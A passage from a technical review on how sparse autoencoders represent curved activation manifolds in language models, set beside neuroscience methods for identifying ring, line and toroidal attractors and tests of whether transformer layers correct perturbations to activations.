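For a circle, the third condition requires all similarities to be below 1/3. Any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute similarity of at least 1/2, so the theorem covers only dictionaries with exactly two directions in the circle's plane. The objective favours more than two, as the weekday example showed. The theorem also assumes an idealised procedure that calculates the strengths by picking directions one at a time to fit each activation. A trained encoder has to calculate them in one pass and may do worse. So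 the theorem shows what a suitable dictionary could do, but gives little reason to expect training to produce one.

To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic 128-dimensional activations, each the sum of points from four of 48 manifolds. The manifolds had eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They trained autoencoders with 512 directions on these activations, varying the number active at once from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they picked the directions that best explained it, about as many as its subspace has dimensions, and measured how much of its true contribution to the activations these directions reconstructed.

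This score peaked when about four directions were active. Unrelated manifolds shared directions when fewer were active, and redundant directions covered the same points when many more were. The peak came at fewer directions than expected. The manifolds' subspaces have 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four manifolds at once should take ten or eleven active directions. The groups of directions belonging to each manifold were indeed clearest when roughly 8 to 16 directions were active.

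### Dilution in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues then trained autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 directions each, and analysed the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. For manifolds such as temperature, colour and the year, they added directions one at a time, starting with the most useful. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of directions exceeded the dimension of the manifold's subspace, so the autoencoders had not captured the manifolds compactly. Neighbouring directions overlapped too much for shattering, so dilution is the remaining explanation.

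Plotting each direction's strength against the variable's value, as neuroscientists do for a neuron's tuning curve, showed that many directions were active only over a limited range and faded smoothly at its edges. When the variable was a year, some directions responded to particular decades and others to the last digit, rising and falling every ten years. This suggests that a model may represent a year partly as a written number, which a single smooth curve through time would not show.

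Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026), a less technical account of the same work, gives an example of how this affects interpretation. A direction active at the cold end of the temperature manifold was labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and one at the other end had a label about extreme heat and its effects on activities. Each label is accurate, but someone reading them separately would have no reason to suspect a temperature scale.

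Some of the tiling comes from the autoencoder rather than the model. In the space around the weekday ring, autoencoders that keep a fixed number of active directions divided the days by angle, while those with an ordinary sparsity penalty divided them more by straight boundaries. This agrees with *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues), which found on synthetic data that each autoencoder design assumes a particular geometry and fails to recover concepts that don't fit it.

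Only some ordered variables produce neat tiles. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar) compares bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. Directions tiled a one-dimensional curve when the model could work out the value from the token itself. When the model had to combine information from several positions or extract a meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

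### Finding the groups without labels

If a manifold's directions are scattered through the dictionary, researchers have to find out which ones belong together. Cosine similarity is a poor guide, because directions that jointly capture a manifold may be at right angles, and directions that tile opposite sides of it may point in opposite ways. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look at which directions are active together. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

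$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i\,s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i\,s_j$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of an activity pattern $s$, in which $s_i$ is 1 if direction $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often direction $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures whether directions $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together (positive) or to exclude each other (negative), once the model has accounted for all the others. A plain count of joint activity would also link directions that only share a topic, or that are active on almost every input.

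Capture should give positive couplings within a group, since the same directions are active at every point. Shattering should give negative couplings, because a direction for Tuesday is off whenever the one for Friday is on. Dilution gives a mixture of both. The method therefore groups directions by the size of their couplings, ignoring the sign, and then checks that the strengths within each group vary mainly along a few dimensions.

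In a test with three directions each for colours, weekdays and temperature, the Ising couplings separated the three variables clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one direction is active when another is. Cosine similarity did not separate them, although Engels and colleagues had used it to find the weekdays. This may be because their method links similar neighbours in a chain around the ring, and three directions may leave gaps too wide to link. Nine directions are too few to settle which measure is better.

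Applied to a whole dictionary, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which Bhalla and colleagues had already mapped with labels. It also found a group they had not mapped, for the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing, which is the best evidence so far that a search without labels can find something new. But they call such searches unreliable, because many directions respond to several things at once and because dilution, the arrangement they found in practice, has the least distinctive pattern of couplings.

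### Steering with one direction

Researchers often steer a model by strengthening a single direction, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge. This may fail for a variable like the weekday if the autoencoder tiles it with one direction per day. Suppose a researcher wants to change Monday to Tuesday. Adding Tuesday's direction at strength 1 gives (1.62, 0.78), which is on the border between the two days and 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. At strength 2, the activation is closer to Tuesday but 2.7 times as far out. The correct edit adds Tuesday's direction at strength 1 and removes Monday's, which puts the activation on Tuesday.

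Under dilution, a correct edit has to change many strengths together, and the right changes depend on the starting point. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why steering with single directions is often weak or brittle, but they haven't tested it. Their steering experiments moved activations between centroids and didn't use the autoencoder's directions. A direct test would compare steering a variable with one direction to steering it with its whole group of directions.

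### Whether the geometry is scattered or lost

Bhalla and colleagues offer a reasonable defence of sparse autoencoders. They argue that an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, so the problem is interpreting its directions one at a time. They also compared autoencoders of different designs. Individual directions matched poorly, but when they compared only points on one manifold, the arrangement of those points was very similar across autoencoders.

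The first part of this defence depends on what "well" means, because good overall reconstruction doesn't guarantee that any particular manifold is preserved. If an autoencoder explains 85% of the variance, a manifold that accounts for very little of the variance could be mostly in the missing 15%.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. On average, a direction from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others. Most directions reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Yet these unstable directions spanned similar subspaces from run to run, as one would expect if each run produced different directions within the same region.

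This supports the idea that the region can be stable while the directions are arbitrary, but it is weaker evidence about curves. The unstable directions mostly responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments, and removing them hardly affected the model's predictions. Their shared subspace also had an effective dimension around 60% that of the whole activation space, whereas the weekday ring needs only two dimensions.

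Finding a family of similar directions doesn't prove that the representation is a manifold. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that sparse reconstruction can favour splitting or merging features even when researchers know the true ones. The directions could therefore be pieces of a curve or pieces of an ordinary feature that training has split up. The review concludes that curved representations limit what researchers can expect a dictionary of single directions to recover, but don't refute superposition.

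### Looking for manifolds directly

If labels are available, researchers can avoid the problem of regrouping directions. Modell's Manifold Probe, which found the curve for release dates in Llama 2 7B, assumes that an activation has the form

$$x = \phi(z) + \eta(\xi)$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the point on the manifold for the value $z$, and $\eta(\xi)$ is everything else in the activation. If the two parts are independent, the second averages out to a constant, so the average activation for each value traces the manifold. The probe can therefore handle superposition without dividing the activation into sparse directions.

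Modell estimates that the probe could need tens of thousands of labelled examples for the most advanced models, unless researchers first reduce the number of dimensions. When he rotated the functions so that each picked out a stretch of time, linear readouts explained only 34–44% of their variance on works left out of the fit. To steer, he multiplied the curve's vectors by 100 before adding them to the activation. His results are therefore good evidence that the curve's directions affect the model's answers, but not that activations can move along the curve at its natural size.

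Another option is to change the autoencoder's objective. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the dictionary into blocks of directions and penalise the number of active blocks:

$$\tfrac12\lVert x - zD\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_{2,0}$$

The last term counts the blocks with any nonzero strength. Using two directions in a block adds no more to this count than using one, and strengths can be negative, so a single block of two directions can represent a whole circle. This removes the advantage of covering the circle with many narrow directions.

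On synthetic sums of manifolds, a single block recovered 93–97% of the variance of a manifold's contribution, out of an achievable 99%, compared with about 53% in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The test favours the blocks, because Fel and colleagues generated the data from the model of summed manifolds they used to derive the method. Researchers also have to choose the block size, and reconstruction alone always favours larger blocks. For the image model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues chose the size that gave the shortest description of the activations, and found that most concepts had two to four dimensions. They have not yet reported results for language models.

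## How neuroscientists identify and perturb rings and attractors

Labelled prompts and sparse autoencoders can show which set of points activations occupy, but not what a network does after someone pushes an activation off that set or along it, so they can't detect attractors. Neuroscientists have studied attractors for decades because attractors could explain how a brain remembers a direction or position without visual cues. They have developed tests that distinguish an attractor from activity that only looks like one, and in a few circuits they have perturbed the activity directly.

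### Point, line, ring and toroidal attractors

Neuroscientists usually describe the state of a circuit by the firing rates of its $N$ neurons, which makes it a point in an $N$-dimensional space, much like an activation. But the state keeps changing, because the neurons excite and inhibit each other. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. Attractors come in several shapes:

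| Attractor | Stable states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Point | One isolated state, or several | A mouse's choice between two actions |
| Line | A continuous line | Horizontal eye position |
| Ring | A closed loop | The direction an animal faces |
| Torus | The surface of a doughnut | An animal's position, in grid cells |

A grid cell is a neuron that fires whenever the animal is at any of many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. As the animal walks, a group of grid cells with the same spacing therefore repeats the same states, as if identical tiles covered the floor. An animal that leaves one tile enters the next at the opposite edge, so opposite edges correspond to the same states. Joining the opposite edges of a tile gives a torus, on which two angles specify a position.

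When a network has point attractors, its activity either recovers from a perturbation or switches to another attractor. In part of the mouse premotor cortex, activity settles into one of two states while the animal waits to report a choice. When researchers perturbed this activity, it either returned to its original state or switched to the other one, and after a switch the mouse made the wrong choice.

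When an attractor is a line, ring or torus, the circuit corrects any push off the attractor but not a push along it. This protects a memory against most noise. In a circuit of $N$ neurons, a random push of length 1 has a component of only about $\sqrt{K/N}$ along a $K$-dimensional attractor, which is 0.01 for a ring in a circuit of 10,000 neurons. These small components still add up, so the remembered value drifts, and the variance of the drift grows in proportion to time. In monkeys that had to remember a direction, activity in the prefrontal cortex drifted in this way, and the drift predicted the animals' errors.

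Positive feedback keeps the activity from fading. In a ring, neurons that prefer similar directions excite each other and inhibit the rest, producing a single bump of activity. If the connections are uniform around the ring, the bump can stay anywhere on it. If they are too uneven, the ring breaks up into separate point attractors. A circuit's states can therefore form a ring even if only a few points on it are stable.

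### Telling an attractor from its input

A ring of states is weak evidence of an attractor. Suppose some neurons have no connections with each other, and each responds to an outside signal that carries the sine and cosine of the animal's heading. Their activity forms a ring and returns to it soon after any disturbance, because the signal resets it. Khona and Fiete therefore regard a low-dimensional set of states and a quick return after a disturbance as necessary but not sufficient evidence of an attractor.

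For neuroscientists, the decisive test is whether the states, and the relations between cells, stay the same over time, in different surroundings, during sleep and without any input that specifies the value. They also expect a circuit that tracks movement to represent equal changes in the variable as equal distances along the attractor. Connections of the right kind between neurons are supporting evidence.

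Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, worked out what pushes should do. They simulated a sheet of 128 by 128 neurons that received only a rat's speed and heading. Over a run of about 260 metres and 20 minutes, the simulated network's estimate of the rat's position went wrong by less than 15 centimetres. They compared this kind of network with models in which each grid cell keeps track of position by itself. Adding the case of a ring that an outside signal imposes gives three sets of predictions:

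| | Attractor | Set imposed by an input | Independent cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a push off the set | State returns | State returns | Pushed cells stay changed |
| After a push along the set | State stays at the new position, and all cells shift together | State returns to the position the input specifies | Only the pushed cells shift |
| Without the input | Relations between cells persist | Set disappears | Relations between cells drift |

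Experimenters therefore cannot tell an attractor from an input by pushing activity off the set, but they can by pushing it along the set and also checking the neurons they did not stimulate.

The circuit that holds the eyes still is one of the best-documented cases. It converts brief commands to move the eyes into steady firing that keeps them in place, even in the dark. Each command pushes the circuit's activity slightly off a line, and the activity quickly returns to the line. The steady firing depends on the network rather than on individual cells, because single neurons do not keep firing after a brief injection of current, and drugs that block the connections between neurons make the memory of eye position fade faster.

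For head-direction cells in rodents, Khona and Fiete cite recordings in which all the states formed a single ring, natural fluctuations away from the ring died out, and the same ring appeared during the dreaming phase of sleep. They call this arguably the most direct evidence of a continuous attractor in the brain. But the experimenters did not perturb the activity in those recordings.

### Counting holes in grid-cell activity

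Researchers can use persistent homology to test for a ring or a torus by counting holes. They place a ball around each recorded state and grow all the balls at the same rate. As the balls merge, their union may enclose holes, which later fill in. A hole that lasts over a wide range of radii probably reflects the shape of the data, while short-lived holes come from noise and gaps.

A simple example is the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring days are 0.868 apart, so the balls around them touch when each has a radius of 0.434. The seven balls then join into one piece with a loop. The loop fills in at radius 1, when the balls reach the centre. Seven points in a tight clump would merge without forming a long-lived loop.

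The same procedure in higher dimensions also detects cavities, like the space inside a balloon. The counts for common shapes are:

| Shape | Connected pieces | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, or shapeless blob | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, applied a version of this method, persistent cohomology, to grid-cell activity from three rats. They identified six groups of grid cells, each with its own spacing, and analysed between 65 and 149 cells per group. They reduced the activity to six principal components before applying the method. While the rats foraged in an open box, all six groups showed one piece, two loops and one cavity that lasted longer than any such feature in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

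The rats also ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorted the cells' regular firing patterns across the floor, but the torus remained. Each cell kept roughly the same place on the torus, shifting by an average of 31.5 degrees between the box and the track, compared with 135.8 degrees for shuffled cells. During sleep, when the rats received no information about their position, the torus appeared in five of the six groups of cells in REM sleep and in four in slow-wave sleep.

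A recording can fail to show an attractor because it includes too few cells or mixes different kinds. One group of cells showed no torus in either phase of sleep, perhaps because it had only 72 cells. Another group, with 111 cells, lost its torus only in slow-wave sleep, and the torus reappeared when Gardner and colleagues kept just the 69 cells that tended to fire in bursts.

The torus did not come from the rats' surroundings, because the floor of a box is flat. It also does not require movement in two dimensions. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports the same shape in mice whose heads were fixed while they ran on a wheel. For other variables, an input could easily produce the shape. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* gives the example of a rotating visual stimulus,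 which could impose a loop on neurons' activity even if their connections did not contribute to it.

Hole counts alone cannot identify a torus, because a sphere with two separate loops attached has the same counts. According to *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, the counts identify a surface only if it is two-dimensional everywhere, has no edges or singular points, and is orientable, unlike a Möbius strip. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* that rhythms in neural activity play a key part in making the torus appear, so the torus does not simply reflect how the cells are connected.

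### Fitting the dynamics and reading their time constants

A line has no holes, so researchers who suspect a line attractor look instead at how fast activity fades in each direction. They fit a model of how the state changes from one moment to the next. The simplest is a linear dynamical system, which Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, write as

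$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + d$$

Here $y$ is the recorded activity, $x$ is a short list of hidden variables that summarises it, and $u$ is the input from elsewhere. The matrix $A$ describes what the circuit does by itself. If $x$ points along an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies it by $\lambda$. Its time constant, in steps, is

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

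At ten steps per second, an eigenvalue of 0.999 gives a time constant of about 100 seconds, and one of 0.99 gives about 10 seconds. If an eigenvalue were exactly 1, activity in the corresponding direction would never fade. Activity that decays much more slowly in one direction than in the others indicates an approximate line attractor. A common measure of this difference is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two longest time constants, which is 3.3 in this example.

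A recurrent switching linear dynamical system uses several matrices because a single matrix cannot describe curved or changing flows. The probability of switching from one matrix to another depends on the current state. Researchers can still calculate eigenvalues and time constants for each matrix.

A long time constant in a fitted model may come from an unrecorded input that rises gradually, because fitting can misattribute the rise to $A$. Sylwestrak, Jo and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations*, inferred a line attractor for recent rewards from a recurrent network trained to reproduce recordings from the mouse habenula, a small structure deep in the brain. Silencing the relevant neurons for two seconds after rewards made the mice worse at adapting when the better option changed. This shows that the neurons matter for the task, but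 it does not test whether their activity stays at a new value after a perturbation moves it there.

### Writing a new heading into a fly's brain

Researchers can watch a ring directly in the fruit fly. E-PG neurons lie around a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the brain, and a single bump of activity moves around it as the fly turns. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, made these neurons sensitive to light and imaged the whole population in tethered, flying flies. They then used a laser to create a second bump elsewhere on the ring.

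As the new bump grew, the old one shrank and disappeared. Once the laser was off, the new bump settled at its natural height, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. The fly's circuit removed both the old heading and the excess activity, whereas adding a vector to a point on the weekday ring left the old day in the sum and made the activation too long.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether strong activity in one place merely blocked sensory input to the rest of the ring. They lit two spots at once, kept one at a fixed power and turned up the other. Above a threshold, the brighter spot always suppressed activity at the fixed one, as expected if the neurons inhibit each other. Another explanation was that the ring is a set of competing points with no order between them, in which case the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away. In darkness, it moved gradually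 to neighbouring positions instead.

When the visual scene shifted abruptly, the bump tended to slide to its new position if the shift was short and jump there if it was long. An edit to a ring attractor can therefore succeed without passing through the values in between.

Moving the bump also affects behaviour. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025), briefly stimulating a related type of neuron made the bump jump while the fly was walking steadily in one direction. The fly typically turned to compensate, and in 40% of trials the turn brought the bump back to where it had started. The bump returned in these trials because the fly moved, but someone who looked only at the neural recording could think the circuit had corrected itself.

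### Pushing activity along and off a line in the mouse hypothalamus

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, compared pushing neural activity along an attractor with pushing it off the attractor in a mammal. Earlier work had fitted a switching model to the activity of neurons in the hypothalamus of fighting male mice and found a slow dimension that followed the intensity of aggression. The slowness might have come from the hypothalamus or from one of its inputs, and only stimulating the neurons directly could show which.

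Aiming light at chosen neurons requires holding the mouse's head still, so the mouse can't fight. But many of these neurons also respond when a mouse watches others fight. In freely moving animals, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the slow dimension were the same for fighting and watching. Vinograd and colleagues therefore let head-fixed mice watch an aggressive mouse attack intruders, and fitted a two-dimensional model to the neural activity. Dimension $x_1$ was slow and ran along the line attractor, and $x_2$ was faster and almost at right angles to it.

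The matrix $C$ gave each neuron's weight on the two dimensions. After removing the other mice, the researchers stimulated five neurons at a time, chosen for their large weights on one dimension and their reliable response to light. Each pulse lasted 2 seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

| Neurons stimulated | During a pulse | After the pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Five $x_1$ neurons | Activity moved along the line | It slipped back slowly but stayed beyond its starting point, and the next pulse moved it further |
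| Five $x_2$ neurons | Activity moved off the line | It returned to near its starting point, and successive pulses did not add up |
| Five $x_2$ neurons, after $x_1$ pulses | Activity moved off the line | It returned to the position that the $x_1$ pulses had reached |
| Random neurons with no weight on either dimension | No movement along $x_1$ or $x_2$ | No movement |

When $x_2$ pulses followed $x_1$ pulses, the activity returned to its new position on the line rather than to its original baseline. This suggests that different points along the line are stable, at least for a while. If the activity had returned to baseline, the circuit might have had only one resting point.

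Movement along the line saturated after the third pulse, which Vinograd and colleagues take as a sign that the line has a limited length. A slow leak would also make each step smaller, but more gradually. With a time constant of 100 seconds and equal pulses, a leak alone would still make the fourth peak about 22% higher than the third. The flattening therefore suggests that the line ends, and repeating the same push cannot increase the stored value indefinitely.

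Several results suggest that the neurons maintain the activity as a network. Unstimulated $x_1$ neurons also accumulated activity, even when the analysis excluded those within 50 micrometres of a stimulated cell. Stimulating a single $x_1$ neuron raised the activity of other $x_1$ neurons but had little effect on $x_2$ neurons. Across eight mice, the strength of these effects explained 87% of the variance in how slowly the activity faded while the mice watched a fight. At rest, brief signals in single $x_1$ and $x_2$ neurons faded equally fast, so the difference between the two groups does not seem to come from the cells themselves.

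To explain how the network could be so slow, Vinograd and colleagues simulated one. In the version without inhibition, its time constant is

$$\tau_n = \frac{\tau_s}{|1-\lambda_{\max}|}$$

where $\tau_s$ is how long the effect of one neuron on another lasts, and $\lambda_{\max}$ measures the strength of the feedback. With fast connections ($\tau_s$ = 0.1 seconds), a time constant of 100 seconds requires $\lambda_{\max}$ = 0.999. Feedback just 1% stronger would then make the activity grow without limit. With slow chemical signals ($\tau_s$ = 20 seconds), $\lambda_{\max}$ = 0.8 is enough, and a 1% increase only lengthens the time constant to 104 seconds. Their simulations favoured slow signals combined with fast inhibition.

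The experiment is good evidence that a push lasts much longer in one direction than in another, and that neurons in the hypothalamus help to sustain it. It is weaker evidence about the aggressive state in the paper's title. Stimulating either group caused no obvious change in the behaviour of the head-fixed mice, so the link to aggression rests on activity recorded while mice fought or watched fights.

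### Learning inside and outside the natural manifold

Another way to probe a circuit is to change what its activity does. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, had monkeys move a cursor through a brain-computer interface, which translates the activity of recorded neurons into cursor movements. They first found the low-dimensional subspace that contained most of the neurons' shared activity, which they called the intrinsic manifold, although it is flat. Then they changed the translation so that the monkey had to either use its existing patterns of activity for different movements or produce patterns outside the subspace.

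Both changes initially worsened cursor control by a similar amount. Within hours, the monkeys learned to use translations that relied on existing patterns, but they learned much less, if at all, when they had to produce patterns outside the subspace.

This is evidence that a circuit's usual patterns reflect constraints on the circuit and are not just a convenient summary of the data. But Sadtler and colleagues did not perturb the neurons, so their results don't show that the circuit corrects perturbations. A pattern that is hard for an animal to produce by itself may still have normal effects when an experimenter creates it.

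### Why brain experiments leave room for doubt

Most of these studies record a small part of a circuit. Burak and Fiete's simulations needed roughly 1,000 to 10,000 neurons for accurate tracking, while Gardner and colleagues analysed at most 149 neurons per group in the box recordings. Activity that seems to return to a line or a torus could still differ from its earlier state in unrecorded neurons. Differences among the recorded neurons can also be missed. Vinograd and colleagues projected activity onto two dimensions, so their plots would not have shown a lasting change at right angles to both.

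Stimulation also differs from natural activity. Shenoy and Kao point out that stimulation usually pushes a circuit outside its manifold unless it is designed not to. Keeping the circuit inside would generally require exciting some neurons and inhibiting others with millisecond precision. Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations*, discuss an experiment in which a decoder tried to identify which neuron had fired from its neighbours' activity. This was much easier when a laser had triggered the firing than when the neuron had fired naturally. They suggest also checking whether a push matches the usual direction of travel through the manifold, since an unusual movement can lead to an ordinary state.

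Activity outside the main manifold may also carry information. Fermino de Oliveira, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1*, used sleep recordings from the visual cortex of mice to find directions in which activity varied more than chance would predict and directions in which it varied less. When the mice were awake, information about their movements was concentrated in the first kind of direction, while information about images was concentrated in both. Pushing activity in a direction that the circuit usually suppresses could therefore change information that the brain uses.

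The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is still that inputs, rather than an attractor, produce the low-dimensional activity. During practised arm movements, activity in the motor cortex follows stable, low-dimensional paths, but later experiments suggested that input from the thalamus drives this activity. Place cells, which fire at particular locations, also have low-dimensional activity in any one room. Khona and Fiete do not count them as an established attractor because the relations between the cells change from room to room and do not last through long periods of sleep.

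### Tests that work on any network

An artificial network removes many of these obstacles. Researchers can record every unit, set the state to exact values, and run the same input again with and without the push. They can also hold the input constant or cut a connection. In a transformer, the later layers take the place of time, and a vector added to the residual stream doesn't fade by itself as a neuron's activity does. The brain experiments suggest the following tests:

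1. **Invariance.** Record the states under varied conditions, including some without any input that specifies the variable. Check that the states and the relations between units stay the same.
2. **Shape.** Count long-lived holes or estimate time constants, and compare the results with those from shuffled data.
3. **Push off the set.** Measure the distance from the set over time in the full space. To find out whether the network is correcting the push, cut the feedback and see whether the state still returns.
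4. **Push along the set.** Check whether the state keeps its new position after the push ends, and whether the units that nobody pushed move with it.
5. **Both pushes in turn.** Move the state along the set, then push it off. An attractor should return it to the new position rather than the original one.
6. **Size and repetition.** Increase the push and repeat it to find where the state starts to jump and where further pushes stop adding up.
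7. **Competing input.** Repeat the pushes with the original input present and absent. If the state goes back along the set only when the input is present, the input is restoring it.
8. **Output.** Check that the network's behaviour changes to match the new position.

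## Whether language models correct pushes to their activations

An attractor needs a rule that a system applies repeatedly. In the mouse hypothalamus, the same connections keep acting on the activity, so a state can persist. A transformer's layers have different weights, and each layer runs only once per token. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls this a non-autonomous map, because the rule changes at every step. An activation therefore can't stay in one state from layer to layer. Researchers can still ask whether a pushed activation returns to the path it would have taken without the push, which is a weaker property than having an attractor.

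Generating text is a true loop, in which the same network produces a token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. This loop could have attractors in the usual sense. It could also be chaotic, with tiny differences growing exponentially. But its state includes all the text so far and the stored results that attention reads from earlier tokens, not just a single activation.

### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

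*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* found the stable regions mentioned at the start by taking pairs of prompts and moving the last token's activation after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's value to the other's. It measured how far the final layer's output had moved at 50 points along the line. In Qwen2-0.5B, moving from "The house at the end of the street was very" to the same prompt ending in "in" instead of "very" hardly changed the output at first, then changed it abruptly, then hardly changed it again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

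Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. Models with random weights showed almost no jump. The results were similar for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma.

Later work calls the flat stretches activation plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, point out that these plateaus matter for steering, because moving an activation most of the way from its value on one input to its value on another can have very little effect. An output that barely changes doesn't by itself show that the network removed the push.

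### How a push can fade without correction

Suppose a researcher adds a push $\delta$ to the residual stream after layer $\ell$. By layer $L$, the pushed run differs from the ordinary run by

$$\delta_L = \delta + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (c'_k - c_k)$$

where $c_k$ is what layer $k$ adds in the ordinary run and $c'_k$ is what it adds in the pushed run. Correction means that the sum points against $\delta$ and cancels some of it.

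Later layers can appear to correct a push when they only dilute it. Suppose they add exactly what they would have added without the push, so the sum is zero. If the activation has length 10 and the push has length 5 at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the pushed and ordinary activations is 0.89. If later layers then lengthen the ordinary activation to 50, the similarity rises to 0.995, although the push is as large as before. This matters because each layer reads a normalised copy of the activation, rescaled to a standard length, and in that copy the push has shrunk from half the size of the ordinary activation to a tenth. Normalisation also discards whatever part of a small push points along the activation.

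Saturation is another possible explanation. Shinkle notes that attention can produce something like a plateau through the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a token attends to two others, and an interpolation moves the first one's score minus the second's evenly from −8 to 8. The weight on the first is 0.0003 at the start, 0.018 a quarter of the way through, 0.5 at the midpoint and 0.982 three quarters of the way through. The weight changes slowly near both ends and quickly in the middle, even though no layer has removed any of the change.

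| Measurement | Dilution | Saturation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between pushed and ordinary activations | Shrinks as activations grow | Shrinks as activations grow | Shrinks |
| Push itself, before any rescaling | Keeps its size | Keeps its size | Shrinks |
| What later layers add | Stays the same | Stays the same below a threshold | Changes to oppose the push |
| Output as the push grows | Changes gradually | Flat, then a jump | Flat, then a jump |

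Dilution therefore cannot fully explain the plateaus, but saturation still might. The plateaus also seem to be learned, since models with random weights lack them even though they also add and normalise. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found no comparable plateaus around artificial activations assembled from a sparse autoencoder's directions. So the plateaus surround the activations that a model really produces. This is consistent with correction, but also with attention that is selective only on familiar inputs.

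A direct control would add the later layers' contributions from an unpushed run to the pushed activation and compare the result with the real pushed run. Any difference is the later layers' response to the push.

### Pushes followed through the layers

The earlier claim that activations drift back to their usual path comes from *Transformer Dynamics*, which followed one prompt through Llama 3.1 8B. It replaced the activation with points from a grid in the plane of the first two principal components. Activations displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 came back close to their usual path, while those displaced at layers 0 and 31 often ended up far from it. The result at layer 31 is weak evidence against correction, because that is the model's last layer and almost no computation remains to bring the activation back.

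The returns are also hard to interpret. The plots show only two dimensions out of 4,096. Activations in this model grow with depth, so a push of fixed size would shrink relative to them, but the returns were not compared with this dilution. If the earlier tokens kept their ordinary activations, attention could also have copied the usual content back from them.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added vectors for concepts such as "origami" to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tracked the change through later layers. The cosine similarity with the ordinary run moved back towards 1, as dilution would predict. But the raw component along the added vector also shrank, roughly exponentially. Dilution and saturation can't explain that, so some layers must have written in the opposite direction to the vector.

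However, they showed the decay only in a plot and did not report the total size of the difference, so part of the push may have moved into other directions. The effects of a push do spread. When Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of ten sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which one, it identified the correct sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a version with five sentences, all 32 attention heads in the next layer increased their attention most to the sentence with the added vector.

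Jaca and colleagues made tiny pushes to one token's embedding in a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured the total size of the resulting difference in activations. The difference grew rapidly over the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to the size of the original push (a fitted exponent of 0.993, where 1 means proportional). Results for a second model, Phi-4-mini, were similar. An attractor would shrink small disturbances rather than amplify them and then maintain their size. Attention and the MLPs both amplified pushes in at least some directions, and normalisation counteracted the growth.

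### Layers that write against the previous layer

The clearest evidence of active opposition comes from runs without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. Over about 100,000 tokens, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions averaged about −0.2. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity within 0.016 of zero. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The pattern appeared in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), mostly in the first two thirds of the layers. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

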